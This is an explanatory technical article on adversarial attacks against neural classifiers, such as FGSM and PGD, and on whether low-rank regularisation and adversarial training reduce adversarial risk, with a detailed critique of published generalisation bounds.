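# Low-rank regularisation and adversarial training as defences for neural classifiers: the theory and the evidence

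## What are adversarial attacks, and what is the rank of a weight matrix?

A neural classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or apps, into categories. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier label it wrongly. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) describes makers of stalking software who slightly rework an app so that a security filter misses its call recording but still reports its location tracking. The software then passes for a parental control app. The many proposed defences include low-rank regularisation, which restricts the matrices of numbers inside the classifier, and adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked inputs.

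In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered inputs adversarial examples. Some of their tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Alterations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of small networks to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and an attack mostly consists of finding a direction that causes errors.

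### Classifiers, budgets and risk

A network with three layers computes

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)).

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, such as pixel values. Each W is a weight matrix, a grid of numbers that training adjusts, and φ is an activation function that acts on each number separately. The most common activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output f(x) holds one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Training lowers a loss L, which is large when the scores favour the wrong label.

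An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x. The attack budget ε is the largest size of δ allowed, as measured by a chosen norm. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of them by up to about 0.031. If all of them change by that much, the l2 norm of δ is about 1.74. An l2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker change three of the numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which the l-infinity budget forbids. Results under different norms are therefore not directly comparable.

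Adversarial risk is the expected loss when every input gives way to its worst version within the budget:

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where E averages over all the inputs x and true labels y that the classifier might meet. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, subtract the ordinary expected loss from this quantity to isolate what the attacker adds. Nobody can average over all possible inputs, so in practice researchers average over a sample. The difference between the expected loss and the average loss on the training data is the generalisation gap, and it exists for attacked inputs just as it does for clean ones.

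Attackability loosely means how much damage an attacker with a given budget can do to a classifier's outputs. Yang and colleagues study multi-label classifiers, which give a separate yes or no for each of several labels. They measure attackability on a single input by the largest number of labels an attacker can flip, and over the whole range of inputs by adversarial risk. Experimenters more often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget.

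### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the harm done by tiny changes to the way their effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who raises each input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, shifts the score by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n, while the l-infinity size of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 1/255, roughly the finest step an 8-bit image can record, the score moves by 1.2.

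Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats the whole network as if it were such a sum. The attacker runs the input through the network and computes the loss for the true label. Backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses, then gives the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how fast the loss rises with each input number. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input number by the full budget in that direction:

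x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

For an l2 budget, the attacker instead adds the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. The method is exact on a linear model. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate on FGSM examples with an l-infinity budget of 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear, and the slope at the original input may be a poor guide at the edge of the budget. FGSM's design favours speed over the best possible attack, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and many small steps do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works this way:

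1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If the step has left the budget, return to the nearest allowed point. Under l-infinity this means clipping each number to within ε of its original value; under l2 it means shrinking the whole change to length ε.
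5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked it in three ways, each with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

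Adding more steps eventually stops helping. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks will seldom find points with much higher loss than PGD does. Because this evidence comes from sampling, there could still be isolated high-loss points that no run found.

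### Adversarial training as a contest

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the aim is to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximisation is the problem the attacker tries to solve, and the expression to the right of "min" is the adversarial risk defined above. For each batch of training data, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, replaces the clean inputs with the attacked ones, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

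Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies updating the weights using the gradient at the worst perturbation. For smooth functions, this gradient gives a descent direction for the outer problem. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples, and on MNIST this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the improvement may not carry over to other attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

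### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

When an attack finds no adversarial example, one may still exist that a better search might have found. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes that bound too high.

The problem is worst when a model fails to give attackers useful gradients, which is called gradient masking. For example, if a classifier first rounds every pixel to a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM can't use it. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by running the rounding step as usual in the forward pass but ignoring it when computing the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed this method and others like it, and tested them on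 nine defences accepted that year by the machine learning conference ICLR. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient masking. These include a one-step attack beating a repeated one, an attacker without access to the network's weights doing better than one who has it, and random guessing finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Attack success should also rise as the budget grows, and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. Many later papers treated passing these checks as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, because the checks do not catch every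 case of masking.

Testing with several different attacks is more reliable. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which need the network's gradients and some of which do not. It also invites attacks tailored to particular defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. Robust accuracies deserve less trust when a paper reports only FGSM results, as is the case for several of the low-rank experiments.

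### Singular values and rank

Low-rank regularisation acts on a classifier's weight matrices. Multiplying an input by a matrix stretches it by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, a 4 by 4 matrix with 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has those four numbers as its singular values. It stretches an input change of length 0.1 along the first axis to 0.2, and shrinks a change of the same length along the last axis to 0.01. The table gives the usual summary measures for this matrix before and after its smallest singular value is set to zero.

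| Measure | How to compute it | All four values | With 0.1 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of non-zero singular values | 4 | 3 |
| Spectral norm | largest singular value | 2 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm | square root of the sum of squares | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Nuclear norm | sum of the singular values | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank | nuclear norm ÷ Frobenius norm | 1.57 | 1.53 |
| Condition number | largest ÷ smallest non-zero value | 20 | 4 |

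Rank is a crude measure because a singular value of 0.1 counts as much as one of 2. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, use effective rank as a smooth substitute. A rank-4 matrix whose four nonzero singular values are equal has an effective rank of 2, the square root of its true rank. The example matrix has an effective rank of 1.57 because its first two singular values account for most of the stretching.

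Multiplying the whole matrix by ten makes all three norms ten times larger but doesn't change the rank, the effective rank or the condition number, which depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values. A matrix of very low rank can therefore still stretch its input enormously. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) uses the condition number to bound the percentage change in the output that a given percentage change in the input can cause.

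### From one layer to a whole network

The corresponding measure for absolute change is the Lipschitz constant, a function's largest ratio of output change to input change. For a single matrix under the l2 norm, it is the spectral norm. Common activation functions usually have a Lipschitz constant of 1 or close to it. Luo (2026), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, lists 1 for the ReLU, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for the GELU.

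Szegedy and colleagues put these facts together in a short argument. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so for one layer

‖φ(W(x + δ)) − φ(Wx)‖ ≤ ‖Wδ‖ ≤ σ₁(W) ‖δ‖,

where σ₁(W) is the spectral norm of W. The output change of the first layer is the input change of the second, which can stretch it by at most its own spectral norm, and so on to the end. The Lipschitz constant of the network is then at most the product σ₁(W₁) × σ₁(W₂) × … × σ₁(W_k) over its k layers.

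If a classifier has Lipschitz constant K and its top score leads the runner-up by a margin m, no attack with l2 length below m/(√2 K) can change the label. For a given margin, a smaller K therefore rules out larger attacks. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives an upper bound on K, but this product is very large for ordinary networks, and Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large bound does not show whether a network is vulnerable. Their bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000.

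Much of that is slack, because the product assumes that the direction each layer stretches most feeds straight into the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer scales the first axis by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product bound is 4, but with no activation in between, the two layers together shrink every input to a fifth of its length. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product arguably the most popular bound for large networks because it is so easy to compute, but warns that it can be far too conservative. Computing the constant exactly is impractical for networks of any substantial size. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that this is NP-hard even with two layers, which means that no known method stays fast as the network grows. With three ReLU layers, even approximating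 the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). The product bound also does not carry over to every architecture, because standard self-attention, the core of the transformer models behind today's chatbots, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, as Luo notes.

### Lowering the rank, and two claims

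There are three common ways to lower the rank of a weight matrix:

- A trainer can add the nuclear norm to the loss as a penalty, which presses on all the singular values and drives the small ones towards zero.
- After training, an engineer can cut off the singular values below some threshold, as in the last column of the table.
- A trainer can store the matrix from the start in the factorised form W = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are tall and narrow with r columns, S is a small r by r core, and the rank can never exceed r.

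The factorised form also saves memory, which is why much of the work on low rank comes from people who want to compress networks. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while its factors at rank 50 have 102,500. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) keeps the columns of U and V perpendicular and of length one. The non-zero singular values of W are then those of S, so a trainer can monitor and control them with little computation.

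Yang and colleagues used their 2020 bound on adversarial risk to argue that a classifier becomes harder to attack if its weight matrices have lower rank, or if adversarial training lowers its loss on the worst versions of its training inputs. But Savostianova and colleagues found that low-rank training can make a classifier easier to attack, and Barsbey and colleagues argue that it can concentrate a network's sensitivity in a few directions that attackers then exploit. Evidence for either claim has to come from attacks at least as strong as PGD, with the norm and the perturbation budget stated.

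## Why would lower rank reduce the bound on adversarial risk?

Yang and colleagues' 2020 bound on adversarial risk is the sum of the worst-case loss on the training examples and an allowance for the generalisation gap. Adversarial training lowers the loss, and lower rank reduces the allowance because a low-rank matrix has fewer free parameters and so less capacity to fit chance patterns in the training data. This argument is about generalisation and has almost nothing to do with the attacker.

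### The bound for a linear classifier

Theorem 1 concerns a multi-label classifier made of a single weight matrix W, which turns d input numbers into m scores, one per label. The true labels form a list y of m entries, each +1 or −1, and the loss is the l2 distance ‖y − Wx‖. The other quantities are:

- n, the number of training examples
- B, the greatest l2 length of any input
- ε, the attack budget in the l2 norm
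- R, the rank of W
- Λ, a cap on the spectral norm of W
- C, the spectral norm of W or 1, whichever is larger
- p, the probability that an unlucky training sample makes the bound fail

With probability at least 1 − p,

adversarial risk ≤ worst-case training loss + 96 √(BΛR(1 + BΛ) / n) + 12√π · C(m + 2B) / √n + (m + BΛ) √(ln(1/p) / 2n).

After the worst-case training loss come the rank term, the diameter term and the confidence term, in that order. A further inequality ties the worst-case training loss to the ordinary one:

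worst-case training loss ≤ average loss on clean training examples + Cε.

### How rank enters the proof

The proof starts from the fact that the loss is Lipschitz. If the input moves from x to x′ and the labels from y to y′, the loss changes by at most σ₁(W)‖x′ − x‖ + ‖y′ − y‖, which is at most C times the combined distance. An attacker who moves an input by ε can therefore add at most Cε to the loss.

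Generalising from training examples to new ones is harder, because the usual theory assumes that both come from the same fixed distribution. Attacked examples come from a different distribution, which depends on the classifier under attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) addresses this using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into another. If an attacker moves every example by at most ε, the new distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance of ε from the old one. A bound on the risk under the worst distribution within that distance therefore also holds for the attacker's distribution.

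The size of the allowance depends on how many different loss functions training could have produced. There are infinitely many, so the proof uses the covering number N(u), which is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within u of one of them on every possible input. For example, if the class consists of the functions wx, with the slope w and the input x both between −1 and 1, then ten functions with slopes −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9 cover it to within 0.1. Two independent slopes need about a hundred functions at a similar resolution, and k slopes need about 10ᵏ. The logarithm of the covering number therefore grows in proportion to the number of free parameters.

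For the linear classifier, Yang and colleagues give the bound

N(u/2) ≤ (1 + 4BΛ/u)^R,

with the rank in the exponent. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard tool, then adds up the square root of the logarithm over all resolutions:

κ = ∫ √(ln N(u/2)) du ≤ 4 √(BΛR(1 + BΛ)).

Tu and colleagues' theorem bounds the gap between expected and average worst-case loss. The bound includes the term 24κ/√n, and substituting for κ gives the rank term. The theorem also gives the confidence term and the diameter term, named here after the greatest distance between any two labelled examples.

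### The bound for a network

Theorem 2 extends the result to a network with k layers. Layer i has d_i outputs, a weight matrix of rank R_i with spectral norm at most Λ_i, and an activation function with Lipschitz constant ρ_i. The rank term becomes

96 √(m k Λ_k) · Σ R_i √(d_i Λ_i C_i) / √n,

where the sum runs over the layers. The factors C_i measure how much a change at one layer can grow on its way to the output. The paper numbers them from the output backwards: C₁ is ρ_k, C₂ is ρ_k ρ_{k−1} σ₁(W_k), and so on. The confidence term is 2m √(ln(1/p) / 2n). The diameter term and the Cε inequality keep their form, but C is now the product of all the ρ_i and all the spectral norms, or 1 if that is larger. This version comes from the paper's supplement; the main text prints d in several places where the proof has the number of layers.

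The rank term is a sum because the covering numbers of the layers multiply, so their logarithms add. The derivation assumes activation functions with bounded outputs, such as the sigmoid or tanh, so it does not cover ReLU networks. It also has √R_i inside the integral but R_i in the result. Using the larger R_i keeps the upper bound valid but makes it look more sensitive to rank than the argument requires.

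For a tanh network with 100 hidden units, 16 labels and spectral norms of 1, trained on 1,000 examples, the rank term is about 3,850 if both weight matrices have rank 16 and about 240 if both have rank 1. Both values far exceed 8, the maximum possible loss of such a network. Lowering only the output layer to rank 1 leaves the term at about 2,820, and Yang and colleagues penalised only the output layer in their network experiments.

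### What each defence changes

Adversarial training reduces the worst-case training loss less directly than the bound suggests, because PGD only approximates that loss. The theory of Tu and colleagues also allows a stronger attacker than the one used in training. Since the Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement, their attacker may move half the examples by 2ε and leave the other half unchanged. Ordinary adversarial training limits how far each example can move, so the loss it reduces is smaller than the one in their theorem.

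Lowering the rank reduces the rank term, which does not contain the attack budget. The budget appears only in Cε, where it multiplies the spectral norm or, for a network, the product of spectral norms. Lowering the rank does not reduce Cε, which can be very large. With a product of about 790,000, the figure for AlexNet, an l2 budget of 0.01 would add about 7,900 to the bound.

Yang and colleagues also state a bound for the case with no attacker. It has the same rank term with the same constant, and lacks only Cε. The theorem therefore supports low rank equally whether or not attacks are expected. Yang and colleagues note that low rank helps in the attack-free case, and they connect the two cases by citing earlier work that links good generalisation with robustness to noise.

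A small generalisation gap does not guarantee low adversarial risk. It means only that the network does about as well on attacked test examples as on attacked training examples, and it may do badly on both. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, report an extreme case. They trained VGG-19, an image classifier, on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with PGD. It misclassified 100% of the attacked images in both the training and test sets, so its robust generalisation gap was zero.

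### How large is the bound?

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 16 labels, and that the inputs and the spectral norm are at most 1. One data set in the paper is about this size, with 966 stalking apps and 16 labels. The table gives each part of Theorem 1 at 95% confidence.

| Part of the bound | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training loss | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | adversarial training |
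| Rank term | 4.3 | 17.2 | lower rank, smaller spectral norm, more data |
| Diameter term | 12.1 | 12.1 | spectral norm closer to 1, more data |
| Confidence term | 0.7 | 0.7 | smaller spectral norm, more data |

The label list y has length √16 = 4, and the scores Wx have length at most 1. The loss therefore lies between 3 and 5 for every classifier of this kind, so the true generalisation gap cannot exceed 2. The bound allows a gap of up to 17.1 at rank 1 and 29.9 at rank 16. It falls below 2 only with more than about 73,000 training examples at rank 1, or about 224,000 at rank 16.

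Some of the slack is easy to remove. Two lists of 16 labels are at most 8 apart, but the proof allows for a distance of 16. Correcting this reduces the diameter term to 6.7, which is still above the largest possible loss. More slack comes from a factor in the diameter term. In the bound of Tu and colleagues, this factor depends on the budget and makes the term zero when the budget is zero. Yang and colleagues replaced it with C, so the term remains at full size even when there is no attack.

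A bound this loose cannot show which of two classifiers is safer. If the bound is 17 for one and 30 for the other, but neither risk can exceed 5, either may be the safer one. The bound also cannot determine how far to lower the rank, because too low a rank raises the training loss and the bound is far too coarse to show where that increase outweighs the benefit. It does suggest a hypothesis for experiments, which is that a lower rank may narrow the gap between attacked training loss and attacked test loss when the spectral norm is held fixed and training data is scarce.

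### A gap in the covering step

The rank term also rests on a step that does not hold as written. The lemma behind it bounds the covering number of an operator T of rank R by (1 + 2‖T‖/u)^R, where ‖T‖ is the operator's norm. This is the number of balls of radius u that is enough to cover the outputs of a single fixed matrix, which fill a region with R dimensions. But the proof requires a cover of the loss functions of all the matrices that training might have chosen.

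With one label, W is a single row of d weights, so its rank is at most 1, and the lemma gives a covering number of 21 at resolution 0.1 whatever the value of d. But the largest difference between two such classifiers on any input is exactly the distance between their weight vectors. Covering the class therefore means covering a ball in d dimensions, which takes at least 10^d functions at that resolution. For d = 100, the proof uses a covering number of 21, when the true number is at least 10^100.

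A matrix of rank R with d inputs and m outputs has R(d + m − R) free parameters, which is roughly the exponent the proof should have. With 1,000 inputs and 16 labels, the rank term in the example would rise from 4.3 to about 137 at rank 1, and from 17.2 to about 543 at rank 16. The ratio between the two ranks stays at about 4, so lower rank still means a smaller allowance, though the correction makes the numbers even less useful.

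The paper makes a related mistake when it equates R with the rank of W. It writes the error Wx − y as the matrix [W, −1] applied to x and y together, where 1 is the identity matrix, and states that the rank of this matrix is at most that of W. But the identity block alone gives it rank m. This mistake is easier to fix, because y cancels when two classifiers are compared on the same example, so the larger matrix isn't needed.

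The results of Tu and colleagues point the same way. Their bound for a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a single row of weights, contains a factor of √d even though the rank is 1. For principal component analysis, which uses a matrix of rank k to project m-dimensional data onto a k-dimensional subspace, the corresponding term is proportional to k√m, so it depends on both the rank and the dimension of the data. They warn that their bounds may be loose, partly because covering numbers are an imprecise tool.

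### Analyses that use Rademacher complexity

Most other work on adversarial generalisation measures the size of a class by its Rademacher complexity. Give each of the n training examples a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1, and look for the function h in the class whose values match the signs best. The complexity is the average quality of the best match,

(1/n) E[ max over h of Σ sᵢ h(zᵢ) ],

where zᵢ is the i-th labelled example. A class with only one function scores 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 scores 1. The expected loss exceeds the average training loss by at most twice the complexity of the loss functions, plus a confidence term. For adversarial risk, the functions in the class are the worst-case losses.

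Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied l-infinity attacks on linear classifiers with two classes. If the weight vector has l2 norm at most w, the attack adds at most wε√(d/n) to the complexity. They also proved a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor, so a better proof could not remove the √d. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, ε√d is the 1.74 found earlier. If w instead caps the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, the √d disappears and the 1.74 falls to 0.031. However, the same w is a much stricter cap on the l1 norm, which can be √d times the l2 norm.

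Lowering the rank cannot produce this improvement. A two-class linear classifier has a weight matrix with a single row, so its rank is already as low as possible, yet its bound still contains the factor of √d. An l1 penalty favours matrices with few non-zero entries, which need not have low rank. A 16 by 16 identity matrix has rank 16 and entries that sum to 16, while a matrix of the same size filled with ones has rank 1 and entries that sum to 256. Yin and colleagues tested the l1 penalty on linear classifiers with random samples of 1,000 MNIST digits and found that it could reduce the adversarial generalisation error. For networks, they proved that capping the product of the spectral norms leaves a factor of √d in the adversarial complexity.

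Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the linear result to attacks in any l_r norm. If the trainer caps the l_q norm of the weights, the attack adds a term proportional to

ε · max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/q), 1) / √n.

The bound does not depend on the dimension when 1/r + 1/q is at least 1. A cap on the l2 norm is therefore enough against l2 attacks, while l-infinity attacks require a cap on the l1 norm. The right penalty depends on the attack, and arguments based only on rank necessarily leave this out.

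Their result also helps to judge Theorem 1 when there is only one label, the case where its proof fails most clearly. With 1,000 examples, inputs and weights of length at most 1, and an l2 budget of 0.1, the complexity adds about 0.07 to the bound on adversarial risk, compared with 4.3 for the rank term, and it doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The conclusion of Theorem 1 therefore seems to hold in this case, despite the faulty proof. However, the complexity is small because of the limit on the weight vector's length, not because of rank.

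Networks are harder to analyse. For a single hidden layer with N units, the bound of Awasthi and colleagues contains the factor 1 + √(d(N + 1) ln 36). With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, this factor is about 534. Dividing it by the square root of 60,000, the number of MNIST training images, still leaves more than 2 for a network whose norms and inputs are all at most 1. Awasthi and colleagues describe existing bounds as "too loose and vacuous in many settings".

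### A bound for deep networks

Adversarial risk is harder to bound for deeper networks. Proofs for ordinary networks go through the layers one at a time and treat the inputs to each layer as fixed, but an attacked input depends on the weights of every layer. Earlier work avoided this difficulty by bounding a substitute for the adversarial loss.

Xiao and colleagues solved this by comparing two networks on a shared input. Each network has its own worst version of a given example. Take the network with the higher worst-case loss, and feed its worst input to both. The other network's loss on that input is no higher than its own worst case, so the difference between the two losses there is at least as large as the difference between the two worst cases. Two networks with similar weights must then have similar worst-case losses, and a cover of the weight matrices gives a cover of the adversarial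 losses. For l2 attacks, ReLU networks with k layers and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the adversarial complexity is at most

24 (B + ε) √(P ln 3k) · M₁M₂⋯M_k / √n,

where P is the number of weights and M_j caps the Frobenius norm of layer j. For l-infinity attacks there is a further factor of √d.

This formula does not include rank, but the method can be extended to include it. The method covers the whole set of permitted weight matrices, which is the step missing from the proof by Yang and colleagues. If the permitted matrices have rank at most R, the number of free parameters can replace P, up to constants and logarithms. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 50 has 97,500 free parameters instead of a million, so the square root falls to about 31% of its former value. This would be a sounder basis for the 2020 argument, but the effect is modest. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues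 with VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the bounds exceed 10⁹ for a loss that cannot exceed 1, so bounds a third as large would be no more informative.

Most of that size comes from the product of the norms. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to (B + ε) M₁M₂⋯M_k / √n, so no refinement of the proof can remove the product for the class as a whole. Restricting the matrices to low rank does not remove it either, because a network that passes a single number from layer to layer, with no activation in between, has matrices of rank 1 and already reaches the lower bound. Removing small singular values also barely changes the product. In the earlier 4 by 4 example, the Frobenius norm stayed at 2.29.

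Across 88 VGG models, Xiao and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had larger products of weight norms, relative to their margins, than networks trained on clean images. Adversarial training thus lowers the worst-case training loss but raises the bound's allowance for new examples. For VGG-19, the error on attacked training images fell to 0.02%, but the error on attacked test images was 58.92%. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the norms and the gap between training and test error, but it made the training data harder to fit, and at a setting of 0.01 training failed completely. A rank constraint may involve the same trade-off.

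### When lower rank makes the bound worse

All the comparisons so far hold the spectral norm fixed while the rank changes. If the Frobenius norm stays fixed instead, the spectral norm has to rise as the rank falls, because fewer singular values make up the same sum of squares.

Suppose each of 16 labels has a weight vector of length 1. If the vectors are perpendicular, W has rank 16 and all its singular values are 1. If they all lie along the same line, W has rank 1 and its only non-zero singular value is 4. The Frobenius norm is 4 in both cases. With 1,000 examples and inputs of length at most 1, aligning the vectors lowers the rank term in Theorem 1 from 17.2 to 13.6. But it raises the diameter term from 12.1 to 48.4 and the most an attacker can add from ε to 4ε, so the rank-1 matrix has the larger bound.

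Yang, Han and Zhang also reach a similar conclusion by another route in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021). The paper bounds the adversarial risk of a linear classifier using how much the trained classifier depends on its particular training examples, the attack budget, and how easily one perturbation flips several labels at once. It measures the last of these by multiplying each label's weight vector by its true label, +1 or −1, and finding the length of the longest vector that some of them can add up to. This length is 4 for 16 perpendicular vectors of length 1, and between 8 and 16 for 16 aligned ones, depending on how many labels agree. When the vectors are aligned, an attacker who pushes an input across one label's boundary also pushes it across others.

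On this account, aligned weight vectors help a classifier on clean data because they capture real correlations between labels, but they also make the classifier easier to attack. Fully aligned vectors form a weight matrix of rank 1, so the 2020 theorem supports lowering the rank only when the spectral norm does not rise to compensate. A nuclear-norm penalty tends to shrink the largest singular value along with the small ones, so if it makes a classifier harder to attack, the improvement may come from the smaller spectral norm.

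## Does lower rank make a layer less sensitive to small changes in its input?

Lower rank can make a layer less or more sensitive to small changes in its input. A layer of rank r responds to changes in only r perpendicular directions, and changes perpendicular to all of these don't affect its output. If real inputs never vary in those other directions, removing the layer's response to them gives an attacker fewer directions to exploit without making the classifier less accurate on real inputs. But the layer's sensitivity in the remaining r directions depends on its singular values, which may stay the same, shrink or grow as the rank falls.

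### Data that lie in a subspace

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, but a classifier may still give them non-zero weights. An attacker can then change the score by brightening the corners. Setting these weights to zero prevents this without changing the scores on clean digits.

More generally, suppose that all inputs lie in a subspace with k dimensions, fewer than the n numbers in each input. Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto this subspace, a matrix that keeps the part of an input inside the subspace and removes the rest. Placing Q in front of a classifier f changes nothing on clean inputs, because Qx = x. On an attacked input, the new classifier computes

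f(Q(x + δ)) = f(x + Qδ).

A projection never makes a vector longer, so if δ is within an l2 budget, Qδ is too. So any l2 attack on the new classifier has the same effect as a permitted attack on the old one, and the adversarial risk cannot rise. This holds for any classifier, including a deep network, where the projection turns the first weight matrix W into WQ, whose rank is at most k.

The benefit of projection depends on how much of W lies outside the data subspace. Each gradient update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs, so it lies inside the subspace. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the part of W outside the subspace at its random starting value, and projection removes that part. Langenberg and colleagues note that projection has no effect if the weights already lie in the subspace, though they consider this unlikely with noisy data.

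Ordinary weight decay also provides this benefit of low-rank regularisation. Like a nuclear-norm penalty, it shrinks the outside part of W, because doing so lowers the penalty without affecting the training loss.

Real data usually lie near a subspace rather than exactly in it, so projecting them onto it changes some predictions on clean inputs. A direction in which images vary little may still be the one that separates two classes. Lowering the rank may also remove the wrong directions. Dropping the smallest singular values removes the directions that the layer stretches least, which need not be the ones in which the data vary least. Barsbey and colleagues mostly argue that compression harms robustness, but they allow that it could help by removing directions in which the data don't vary.

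### The condition for l-infinity attacks

A projection can make a change larger in the l-infinity norm, so it needs to meet a further condition to help against l-infinity attacks. Langenberg and colleagues give one for a two-class linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of the score w·x. An attacker who can change each coordinate of x by at most ε can shift this score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Projection replaces w with Qw, so it helps if ‖Qw‖₁ is smaller than ‖w‖₁.

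The condition uses effective sparsity, s(w) = ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂. This is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and √n if all n weights have the same size. Theorem 1 states that if the data lie in the subspace and s(Qw) ≤ s(w), then projection leaves the clean error unchanged and does not increase the error under l-infinity attacks. The main step of the proof is

‖Qw‖₁ = s(Qw) ‖Qw‖₂ ≤ s(w) ‖w‖₂ = ‖w‖₁.

The inequality follows from the condition on effective sparsity and the fact that projection never lengthens w. The printed proof states the condition backwards, as s(Qw) ≥ s(w), and its last step does not follow from that. The theorem itself has the inequality in the right direction and is correct.

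Without the condition, projection can make l-infinity attacks more effective. Suppose each input has 17 numbers and is a multiple of (4, 1, 1, …, 1), and a classifier uses only the first number, with a weight of 1. Projection changes the first weight to 1/2 and the other sixteen to 1/8 each. The l2 length of the weight vector falls from 1 to 0.71, but the sum of absolute weights rises from 1 to 2.5. The projected classifier gives the same scores on clean data, but an l-infinity attacker can shift them 2.5 times as far.

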